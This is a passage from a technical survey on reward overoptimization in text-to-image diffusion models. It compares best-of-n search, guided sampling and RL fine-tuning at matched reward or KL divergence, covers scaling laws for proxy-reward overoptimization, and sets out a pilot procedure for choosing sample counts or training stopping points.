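| 6.5 | 2.0 | 27 | 4.6 |
| 7.2 | 5.8 | About 1,800 | 13 |
| 8.0 | 12.5 | About 2 million | 29 |
| 9.5 | 32 | About 10¹⁵ | 73 |

The last row is roughly the gain of the unpenalized DDPO run in the PRDP sweep. An increase from 5.5 to 9.5 is eight standard deviations if σ is 0.5, which no practical search over independent samples could match. Comparing best-of-16 with such a model mostly shows that the fine-tuned model was optimized far more. Matching a model that scores 7.2 would take nearly two thousand images per prompt if σ is 0.5 and about four million if it is 0.33.

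The KL columns assume that base scores are sub-Gaussian, and the best-of-n column assumes that they are exactly normal. A heavier upper tail matters most for the largest gains. The evaluator can't check for a heavier tail directly in that range, because a sample of a few thousand images contains almost none that score more than 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, best-of-n would gain eight standard deviations with about 4,500 images, at a divergence of only 7.4 nats.

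Measuring σ is easy. With 64 base images for each of 45 prompts (2,880 in total), the evaluator can compute the variance for each prompt and average the results.

### Search against fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues compared DAS with several fine-tuning and guidance methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The aesthetic score test used animal names as prompts, and the PickScore test used prompts from the HPSv2 collection. Both evaluations used prompts that were not in the training set. The fine-tuning methods were DDPO, AlignProp with and without a KL penalty, and TDPO, an RL method designed to reduce overoptimization. The PickScore test also included Diffusion-DPO, which trains on a fixed set of human preferences.

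The results are plots of the proxy reward against four other measures: HPSv2, ImageReward, LPIPS distance and an entropy computed from CLIP vectors. Most fine-tuned models combined high rewards with low diversity and low held-out scores, and AlignProp's KL penalty made little difference. The guidance methods had low rewards but high diversity and held-out scores. DAS reached rewards similar to or higher than those of the fine-tuned models, with held-out scores and diversity close to those of the guidance methods. With PickScore as the proxy, DAS raised PickScore from 0.220 to 0.256 and HPSv2 from 0.284 to 0.303, while LPIPS distance fell only from 0.662 to 0.647.

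The fine-tuned models' positions in these plots depend on when training stopped. Kim and colleagues trained each method for 200 epochs, but AlignProp usually produced unrecognizable images by the end, even with the penalty, so they used earlier checkpoints. Even earlier checkpoints might have produced better-looking images at a lower reward. DAS also uses more computation per image because it runs 16 particles by default.

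Kim and colleagues also varied the balance between two rewards, optimizing w times the aesthetic score plus (1 − w) times 20 times CLIP similarity for seven values of w from 0 to 1. They ran DAS directly on each weighted sum. For DDPO and AlignProp, they fine-tuned one model on each reward and interpolated the LoRA weights. DAS had the best trade-off between the two scores. For the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog", it consistently included the dog at values of w below 0.9, while the other methods sometimes omitted it. The setup favors DAS, because interpolating weights is a substitute for training a new model at each w that takes less compute. But fine-tuning a model directly on the sum with w = 0.5 did not improve the trade-off.

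In Kim and colleagues' experiments, rewards match most closely in a test where the aesthetic score is a black box that each method may query only 1,024 times. SEIKO, an earlier method for this problem, fits an easily computed substitute for the reward to the scores seen so far and adds a bonus for images whose reward is uncertain. It then fine-tunes the generator on the substitute by reward backpropagation with a KL penalty. The DAS versions use the same kind of substitute but sample with four particles instead of fine-tuning. The UCB versions estimate uncertainty with a linear model, and the bootstrap versions use an ensemble.

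| Method | Aesthetic score (proxy) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | LPIPS distance | CLIP entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO-UCB | 6.88 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 38.5 |
| DAS-UCB | 6.77 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 41.1 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 6.51 | −1.01 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 40.4 |
| DAS-Bootstrap | 6.73 | 1.27 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 40.6 |

SEIKO-UCB's reward is 0.11 higher than DAS-UCB's, but its ImageReward is 1.56 lower. The difference in reward is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because in the DDPO runs above, the steepest decline in ImageReward before the reward peaked was 0.39 for a reward gain of 0.14. The comparison with SEIKO-Bootstrap is stronger evidence and doesn't require matching by reward, because SEIKO-Bootstrap did worse than both DAS versions on all five measures, including the proxy.

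Lee, Kim and colleagues provide a second close match, comparing their own method, DAV, with DAS. DAV uses a guided search to find high-reward images, fine-tunes the model to produce them, and repeats both steps with the updated model. DAV-KL adds a penalty for diverging from the base model.

| Method | Aesthetic score (proxy) | ImageReward | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
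| DAS | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| DAV-KL, two particles | 7.11 | 1.11 | 0.58 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

DRaFT and DAS have the same average reward, but DAS scores much higher on both held-out measures. The diversity gap of 0.19 is large compared with the variation between seeds, which is at most 0.04. The ImageReward gap is less certain because DRaFT's results vary so much. The LPIPS measure does not show whether DRaFT lost variety within prompts or gave different animals the same style and background.

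The comparison with DAV-KL is more favorable to fine-tuning. At nearly the same reward, DAV-KL matches DAS on ImageReward and trails only on diversity. This suggests that much of DRaFT's deficit comes from how it trains rather than from changing the weights in itself. DAV also beats DRaFT on all three measures. DAV cannot be ranked against DAS because its reward is higher but its held-out scores are lower.

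These methods also differ greatly in how much compute they use. DRaFT reached a score of 7.22 after 1.7 GPU hours, while the two-particle DAV-KL run took 91.2 GPU hours. DAS needs no training but repeats its search for every new image. Comparing methods at equal reward does not equalize compute, so the scores should be reported with the compute used for training and for each image.

### Fine-tuning methods stopped at the same score

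In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) matched the proxy reward by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each of seven methods until the aesthetic score was close to 6.0. They then computed 12 other measures. Their own method, SGPO, adds a separate reward to DDPO for each of three stages of denoising. The first encourages the sampler to leave the noisy early stage quickly, the second combines the aesthetic score with exploration, and the third keeps the predicted image close to the base model's output.

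The table shows five of the measures. PickScore is multiplied by 100, and a lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) is better.

| Method | Aesthetic score (proxy) | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | FID | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.280 | 0.916 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.266 | 0.897 | 95.15 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 21.12 | 0.271 | 0.793 | 63.31 | 0.643 |
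| D3PO | 5.970 | 21.10 | 0.276 | 0.829 | 72.37 | 0.640 |
| B2Diff | 6.029 | 21.09 | 0.279 | 0.965 | 53.32 | 0.647 |
| DenseReward | 6.011 | 21.41 | 0.273 | 0.723 | 74.25 | 0.548 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.261 | 0.676 | 101.4 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.278 | 0.998 | 49.36 | 0.653 |

The methods differ substantially even after this small gain. All of them lowered HPSv2, and only SGPO and B2Diff raised ImageReward. TDPO had the lowest HPSv2, ImageReward and LPIPS distance, although its purpose is to reduce overoptimization. SGPO ranked first or second on all 12 measures.

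Because the gains are small, the methods are less closely matched than they appear. TDPO gained 0.558 over the base model, 23% more than SGPO's 0.453, and this difference raises the lowest possible divergence by about half. It explains some of TDPO's poor result but not its low rank, since B2Diff also gained more than SGPO and did far better than TDPO.

SGPO's FID probably overstates its advantage. The base model has no FID value, which suggests that Yan and colleagues measured FID against the base model's images. SGPO's third reward encourages staying close to those images, so its low FID partly reflects its training objective. The PickScore and ImageReward results do not have this problem.

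In another test, Yan and colleagues tracked the methods over a range of aesthetic scores. SGPO showed little sign of reward hacking at scores below 7 and declined slightly beyond that, but stayed ahead of the other methods throughout. Their human study also favored SGPO, but it used PickScore as the proxy, and they did not report whether the models had reached equal rewards.

The table includes no search method. With σ = 0.5, best-of-4 would reach an aesthetic score of 6.0 at a divergence of 0.64 nats. With σ = 0.33, reaching that score would take about 10 images per prompt. Adding best-of-n to the comparison would have taken very little compute and would have shown whether RL has any advantage at this reward besides needing less compute to generate images.

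### Curves of reward against diversity and divergence

A curve with several points for each method can show whether the ranking changes as optimization continues. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) plots such curves for DDPO, DRaFT, ReFL and its own method, SQDF. SQDF uses the gradient of the reward on a predicted final image to update one denoising step at a time, with a KL penalty at each step. It also reduces the influence of early steps, reuses earlier samples, and predicts the final image with a consistency model, a network trained to map a noisy image directly to a clean one.

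In the aesthetic score experiment, each method was trained on 45 animal names and plotted at six evenly spaced checkpoints, the last taken when it reached a score of 8.0 or its maximum. DRaFT and ReFL reached high scores, but their prompt alignment and diversity fell sharply. DDPO never reached the same scores and also lost diversity quickly. With HPSv2 as the proxy, SQDF had the best alignment and diversity at equal rewards.

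This result could come from SQDF's KL penalty, so Kang and colleagues also added one to DDPO and DRaFT and tried three weights for each method. SQDF still had the best trade-off on most measures. The weights ranged from 2 to 4 for SQDF and from 0.2 to 0.4 for DDPO, but only from 0.03 to 0.04 for DRaFT, so DRaFT may have better settings outside the range tested.

The ablation of SQDF shows that comparing methods at unequal rewards can be misleading. Removing the store of earlier samples raised the aesthetic score but lowered both diversity measures.

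| Version | Aesthetic score (proxy) | DreamSim distance | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQDF without consistency model | 7.10 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| SQDF without stored samples | 8.06 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Linear interpolation between the first and last rows gives a DreamSim distance of 0.57 and an LPIPS distance of 0.56 at a score of 7.87, almost exactly the values for full SQDF. All three versions may therefore lie on one curve, with the components changing how far along it training gets rather than how much diversity it keeps at a given reward. Kang and colleagues conclude instead that the stored samples preserve diversity.

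Lee, Kim and colleagues plotted DAV and DAV-KL in the same way, with a point every 10 epochs. Both kept higher alignment and diversity than DDPO, DRaFT and TDPO as the aesthetic score rose. DAV-KL had a lower final reward than DAV but higher diversity and ImageReward, as one would expect from a run that optimizes less. The final scores alone cannot show whether the penalty also improved the trade-off.

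*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) plots reward against KL divergence instead. It shows that more than a dozen fine-tuning methods, including DDPO, DRaFT, ReFL and SQDF, solve versions of the same regression problem. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the change that would raise the reward. Estimates based on the reward's gradient have low variance but can be badly biased when the image is still noisy, while those based only on reward values are unbiased but have high variance.

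They used this analysis to redesign four existing methods. A redesigned RL method for flow models uses more samples for the steps with the noisiest estimates. It raised the aesthetic score faster than the original, but the reward at a given KL divergence was about the same. The redesigned gradient-based methods also learned much faster on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, and their reward at a given divergence remained competitive. Only the redesigned RL method for Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on HPSv2.1, also clearly improved the reward at a given divergence. A large advantage in reward at a given training time can therefore disappear when methods are compared at the same divergence.

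Two of the comparisons lack a KL curve. The VGG-Flow baseline has no defined KL divergence, so that comparison uses the drift in the average denoising step. On GenEval, Lee, Chang and colleagues reached 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the baseline's training compute, but they took the baseline's results from a published figure and could not compute its divergence. They also state that their redesigns do not eliminate reward hacking.

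### Baselines, prompts and base models

In each of these studies, the researchers ran the competing methods themselves and had more reason to tune their own. Kang and colleagues mostly used published settings for the baselines. In the online test with expensive feedback, for example, they kept SEIKO's published penalty but ran SEIKO with 15,360 queries, 15 times as many as Kim and colleagues allowed. SEIKO-UCB reached an aesthetic score of 7.49 and an ImageReward of −1.08, while SQDF-UCB reached 7.87 and 1.10. With the larger budget, a stronger penalty or earlier stopping might have narrowed the gap.

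SEIKO's failure in the earlier test is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, because SQDF also fine-tunes with reward gradients and kept a high ImageReward at a much higher aesthetic score than DAS-UCB had reached. Low diversity may be a more persistent weakness of fine-tuning, since SQDF-UCB's LPIPS distance was 0.51, compared with 0.66 for DAS-UCB in the earlier test. The two tests used different budgets and guidance settings, so these numbers are only roughly comparable.

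DAS is also easier to tune than a fine-tuning method. Kim and colleagues recommend trying four values of α and then five more around the best one, which takes only a few sampling runs, while each new fine-tuning setting requires another training run. This helps users, but it also means a comparison may pair a well-tuned search with a poorly tuned model.

Findings that recur across research groups deserve more weight. Three groups (Kim and colleagues; Lee, Kim and colleagues; and Yan and colleagues) found that TDPO failed to prevent overoptimization of the aesthetic score. The good result for DAS also held when Lee, Kim and colleagues ran it as a baseline, with 50 denoising steps instead of 100.

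The prompts are a more serious limitation. Most of the aesthetic-score experiments use 40 to 45 animal names, and Kang and colleagues trained and evaluated on the same 45. Their HPSv2 evaluation used 48 held-out prompts, and the online test used only six. Prompts such as "snail" can't be used to test whether a model has lost the ability to count objects or place them correctly. Lee, Chang and colleagues found that existing gradient-based methods did much worse when trained on HPSv2.1 with GenEval's prompts, which require specific objects, colors and positions, so rankings from animal prompts may not hold for such tasks.

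The base models are also old, since every close match in reward described here uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022. Yan and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, but after a fixed number of epochs instead of at a fixed reward. A newer model may produce fewer defects for reward optimization to amplify and may satisfy more prompts without it, so the gap between methods could be smaller.

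### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one curve

None of these studies plots reward curves for best-of-n and RL fine-tuning together. Kim and colleagues come closest. One of their plots compares DAS with DDPO and other fine-tuning methods, and another compares DAS with best-of-n and a simpler form of SMC. Both use PickScore as the proxy and HPSv2 as a held-out score on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the data for a joint plot may already exist.

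Results from separate papers suggest a reward level at which best-of-n and RL could be compared. In the MIRA experiments, best-of-50 raised the aesthetic score from 5.37 to 6.11. In the runs by Lee, Kim and colleagues, DDPO raised it from 5.40 to 6.08 after 100 epochs. DDPO's ImageReward was then slightly above the base model's, and its LPIPS distance had fallen only from 0.65 to 0.63. Average scores might therefore differ little between the two methods at this reward, and the comparison would depend on rare defects, variety within prompts and human judgment.

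Such a study would need a manageable amount of compute. Measuring diversity with 32 selected images per prompt at n = 50 takes 1,600 base images per prompt, or 72,000 for 45 prompts. The DDPO run took 18 GPU hours, and repeating it with several seeds would show how much its results vary. Above an aesthetic score of about 7, best-of-n requires too much compute, and SMC is the more practical search method to compare with fine-tuning.

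## Choosing n, guidance strength or a KL penalty

It makes sense to stop optimizing the reward when a held-out measure of quality stops improving. Researchers have fitted curves that describe where this happens for language models, but developers of image generators still have to find the point by experiment.

### Fitted curves from language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how true quality changes as optimization continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

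With d = √KL, the following curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ for each method and proxy. A larger β makes the curve bend down sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula probably fails for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero.

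The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or n ≈ 148.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Any n from 17 to about 2,700 achieves at least 90% of the largest gain, so a rough estimate of the best n is enough. The lower end of that range is better because it takes less computation and limits rare defects more tightly.

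The RL curve peaks at a KL divergence of exp(2α/β − 2), which is much more sensitive to errors in the fit than the best-of-n peak. If α/β is 3, the RL peak is at 55 nats, but overestimating the ratio by 10% moves it to 99 nats. The same error raises the predicted best-of-n peak by only 21%. The logarithm in the RL formula is also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the formula to language models trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. A parabola in d fitted about as well.

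RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score or to lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. A KL budget that suits best-of-n, such as 4 nats, is therefore a poor guide to when to stop RL. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although RL had a lower gold score at first and a higher peak later.

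Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to RL raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024) reports a higher true reward with a penalty, in an experiment on DNA sequences where the true reward was known. Fine-tuning without a penalty reached a proxy reward of 1.0 and a true reward of 0.76, while RL with a penalty reached 0.99 and 0.84.

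### Preference data and the useful budget

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data improved the gold score, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues propose that the largest gain in true reward grows in proportion to

√min(ln M, KL),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. This combines the two ceilings from the section on best-of-n, so once the divergence passes roughly ln M, only more data can raise the gain.

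The useful budget therefore grows slowly, by 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons. For best-of-n, whose divergence is close to ln n − 1, this makes the useful n ten times as large. The rule gives only the rate of growth, because the exact limit also depends on how often a comparison is relevant to a new prompt, which is unknown for image rewards.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to compare the answers in pairs. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold gain at any n.

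For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly worse, but √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M for the two larger proxies. Random errors in about a third of the labels reduced the fit to between 95% and 96%. Reweighting the answers toward the tilted distribution, instead of using best-of-n, gave similar results. These fits describe the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so they only indirectly support the rule for setting a budget.

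### Would either law hold for image rewards?

Nobody appears to have fitted either law to an image reward. The closest experiment is in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), which trained a proxy on rated photographs and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 using the proxy as the reward. The true reward was the LAION aesthetic score, or zero if a vision-language model could not find the requested object in the image. The experiment compared final scores but did not fit a curve against KL divergence.

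Published best-of-n results allow a rough check. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 50 images for each GenEval prompt with FLUX.1-schnell. They selected images with several reward models and measured the share of selected images that passed GenEval. The last column shows results for their own reward model.

| n | KL (nats) | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Su and colleagues |
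|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 70.1% | 70.0% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 71.0% | 71.1% | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| 30 | 2.43 | 71.7% | 71.9% | 74.7% | 76.6% |
| 50 | 2.93 | 71.6% | 71.8% | 74.9% | 78.1% |

The parabola 71.7 − 2.5(d − 1.6)² passes within 0.1 points of every PickScore result and peaks near n = 34. This is weak evidence for the best-of-n law, because the curve has three adjustable parameters and all the points come from the same images. The results for Su and colleagues' own reward do not fit such a curve, because they rise faster per unit of d after n = 30 than before it. The best n for that reward may therefore be above 50.

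Gao and colleagues' curves would hold only if the gold measure remained accurate on heavily optimized images. The experiment would also have to cover enough divergence for the curve to bend, and researchers would have to refit α and β for each proxy, generator and method. For RL, they would have to use the path divergence instead of the image divergence, so the constants would apply to only one sampler.

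Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that rewards are normally distributed and that a comparison gives no information about outputs outside it. The first assumption may not matter much, because the formula still fitted the skewed gold scores they examined. The second is doubtful for images, because a reward model that learns from one comparison to reject a malformed hand can also reject malformed hands in many other pictures. The number of comparisons may therefore understate how much the model has learned.

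*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-n can get worse with larger n only if true quality falls somewhere as proxy rank improves. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent normal noise, quality never falls. With heavy-tailed noise and bounded quality, it eventually returns to the base model's average as n grows. If the proxy's errors are largest for bad outputs, best-of-n can end up worse than random choice. Among 65 combinations of language task and reward model, only six had below-average quality in the top eighth of the ranking, and all six involved writing code.

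### Finding the budget by experiment

A pilot experiment can set the budget without a scaling law.

1. Choose about 100 prompts for the pilot and reserve another set for the final check. Pick a held-out reward that differs from the proxy, and decide in advance how much lost diversity and how many defects are acceptable.
2. Generate images at a range of settings. For best-of-n, one pool of 64 images per prompt covers every n up to 64. For guidance, double the strength from one run to the next. For fine-tuning, save evenly spaced checkpoints.
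3. Plot the held-out reward against n, guidance strength or training step. Resample the prompts to estimate the error.
4. Stop at the peak. If it is flat, choose the weakest setting whose score is within the error of the highest one.
5. Compare the chosen setting with the base model on the reserved prompts, and have people inspect the images for defects.

In the table above, this procedure would choose n = 16 or less for PickScore, since the later gains are only 0.2 points.

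The new prompts are necessary because picking the highest point on a noisy curve is a form of best-of-n. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their measured averages had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would appear better than it is by 1.5 standard errors on average. For the same reason, a held-out reward used to choose among many settings is no longer fully held out.

Gui and colleagues prove that if true quality rises and then falls along the proxy's ranking, the best-of-n curve has a single peak. The best n is then the first at which another sample brings no gain. On measured data, a random dip could trigger this rule too early, so checking the whole curve is safer. They also tested caps on n, choosing each cap on half of the data and evaluating it on the other half. Compared with best-of-32, the caps raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six problem cases and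 by 0.9 points over all 65.

The curve should stop at the size of the pool, because proxy errors that the pilot missed can matter much more at larger n. Suppose the proxy is wrong only about the 0.1% of images it scores highest. At n = 64, this error can change average quality by at most 6% of its full range, so the pilot could easily miss it. At n = 1,000, the limit is 63%.

Too much guidance can also lower the true reward. In a simulation in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023), the sampler aimed for a chosen reward value. As this target increased, the true reward at first rose almost in step with it, then fell as the samples moved away from the training data. A guidance strength chosen in a pilot applies only to the sampler, number of steps and gradient scaling used there. Adding reward damping, which weakens early guidance, would require a new pilot.

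For fine-tuning, stopping at a checkpoint is simpler than tuning a KL penalty, because one run produces the whole curve. *DiT-Air* (2025) describes a model trained on HPSv2 with a method similar to DRaFT. HPSv2 sometimes gave poor images very high scores, so the developers stopped training early to limit the problem. A penalty is worth trying if the best checkpoint has lost too much variety, though the evidence on penalties for images is mixed.

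Some harms, such as lost diversity, produce no peak in the plot to mark where to stop. In *WTF?!* (2026), quadrupling the reward's weight during fine-tuning raised HPSv2 by 0.023 and lowered two diversity measures by 0.022 and 0.013. The plot alone doesn't show whether the higher score is worth the lost diversity, so the procedure sets a limit on that loss before the pilot.

### Combining fine-tuning with best-of-n

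A developer may fine-tune a model and then run best-of-n on its images. Let p_tuned be the fine-tuned model's distribution. Selection multiplies its density by n·u^(n−1), where u is now an image's quantile among the fine-tuned model's images. For a continuous reward, the total divergence from the base model is therefore

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n + E_selected[ln(p_tuned(x)/p_base(x))].

The last term is an average over the selected images. The fine-tuned model's KL divergence is an average over all its images, so adding that divergence to the best-of-n formula generally gives the wrong total.

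Suppose the base model's rewards follow a standard normal distribution and fine-tuning has shifted their mean to 2, a KL divergence of 2 nats from the base model. Best-of-16 on its own produces a divergence of 1.84 nats. Using both produces 7.4 nats, more than the sum of 3.84, because best-of-16 selects the high-reward images that fine-tuning made more common. The combined reward gain is 3.77 standard deviations, and any method needs at least 7.1 nats to achieve this.

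The total can also be smaller than the sum. If selection used the opposite reward, it would pick images that resemble the base model's, and the total would be about 0.3 nats. Adding the divergences is correct if the selection score is unrelated to what fine-tuning changed.

For real images, the upper bound given earlier for best-of-n with a noisy guided sampler also works for a fine-tuned model. Each denoising step of a selected image contributes

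(‖x′ − μ_base‖² − ‖x′ − μ_tuned‖²)/(2σ²),

where x′ is the state the sampler reached, and μ_base and μ_tuned are the two models' predicted means. The sum over steps, averaged over the selected images and added to ln n − (n−1)/n, is the bound.

The maximum defect rate also changes, because best-of-n now selects from the fine-tuned model's images. If fine-tuning raises the share of images with malformed hands from 1% to 5%, best-of-16 could return such an image up to 56% of the time, compared with up to 15% before. A stacked method therefore needs its own pilot, even if each part passed separately.

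### When a better reward helps more than a smaller budget

A better reward can raise the curve, whereas a smaller budget only moves back along it. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, the gain for a given reward cannot exceed α²/(4β), whatever the choice of n. With α = 1, a better reward that lowers β from 0.25 to 0.20 raises this maximum from 1 to 1.25 and moves the peak from 4 to 6.25 nats.

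In Su and colleagues' results, best-of-4 with their reward passed GenEval slightly more often than best-of-50 with PickScore (71.8% against 71.6%). It also diverged less (0.64 nats against 2.93) and used less than a tenth of the images. The comparison somewhat favors their reward, because they trained it on the skills that GenEval tests, such as counting and placing objects.

To see which change would help more, a developer can ask people to pick the best image from the same pool. If a second group clearly prefers the human picks to the proxy's picks at its best n, the reward is the main limitation. If the two sets are about equally good, a better reward would add little, and any further gain would have to come from a larger pool or a better generator.

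The quality of the reward matters even more in RL, where a reward that works well for best-of-n selection can still fail. Su and colleagues trained a second version of their reward on ordinary preference data alone. In best-of-n, this version did only slightly worse than the full one. But when they used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the GenEval score fell from about 46% after 10 iterations to 39% after 50. With the full version, the score reached 61.5%.

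The full version differed only in its training data. Su and colleagues added about 37,000 pairs that match one image with a correct and an incorrect caption, so the model could not rely on which picture looked nicer. In best-of-50, their reward outperformed HPSv3, which was trained on more than a million ordinary preference pairs, on both FLUX.1-schnell and SD-Turbo. HPSv3 also uses a different and larger network, so this result does not isolate the effect of the data. Still, adding pairs of the right kind may help more than the slow growth with ln M would suggest.

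Another option is to lower the reward where it is uncertain. In *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling*, the fine-tuned model reached a higher true reward when the proxy included a penalty for images unlike its training data. The KL penalty had the same weight in both cases, so the improvement came from changing the reward. If inspection reveals a specific fault, a reward that targets it, such as ArtifactReward for structural damage, may also help.

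Developers can also collect new labels during training. Under Gao and colleagues' RL formula, updating the proxy in k equal rounds adds β·d·ln k to the final gold score. This prediction, which they did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add together across rounds. In their online image experiment, Kang and colleagues updated the proxy over four rounds, with 1,024 to 8,192 new scores in each. They did not compare this with a single round using the same number of labels, so the benefit of repeated updates for images is still unmeasured.
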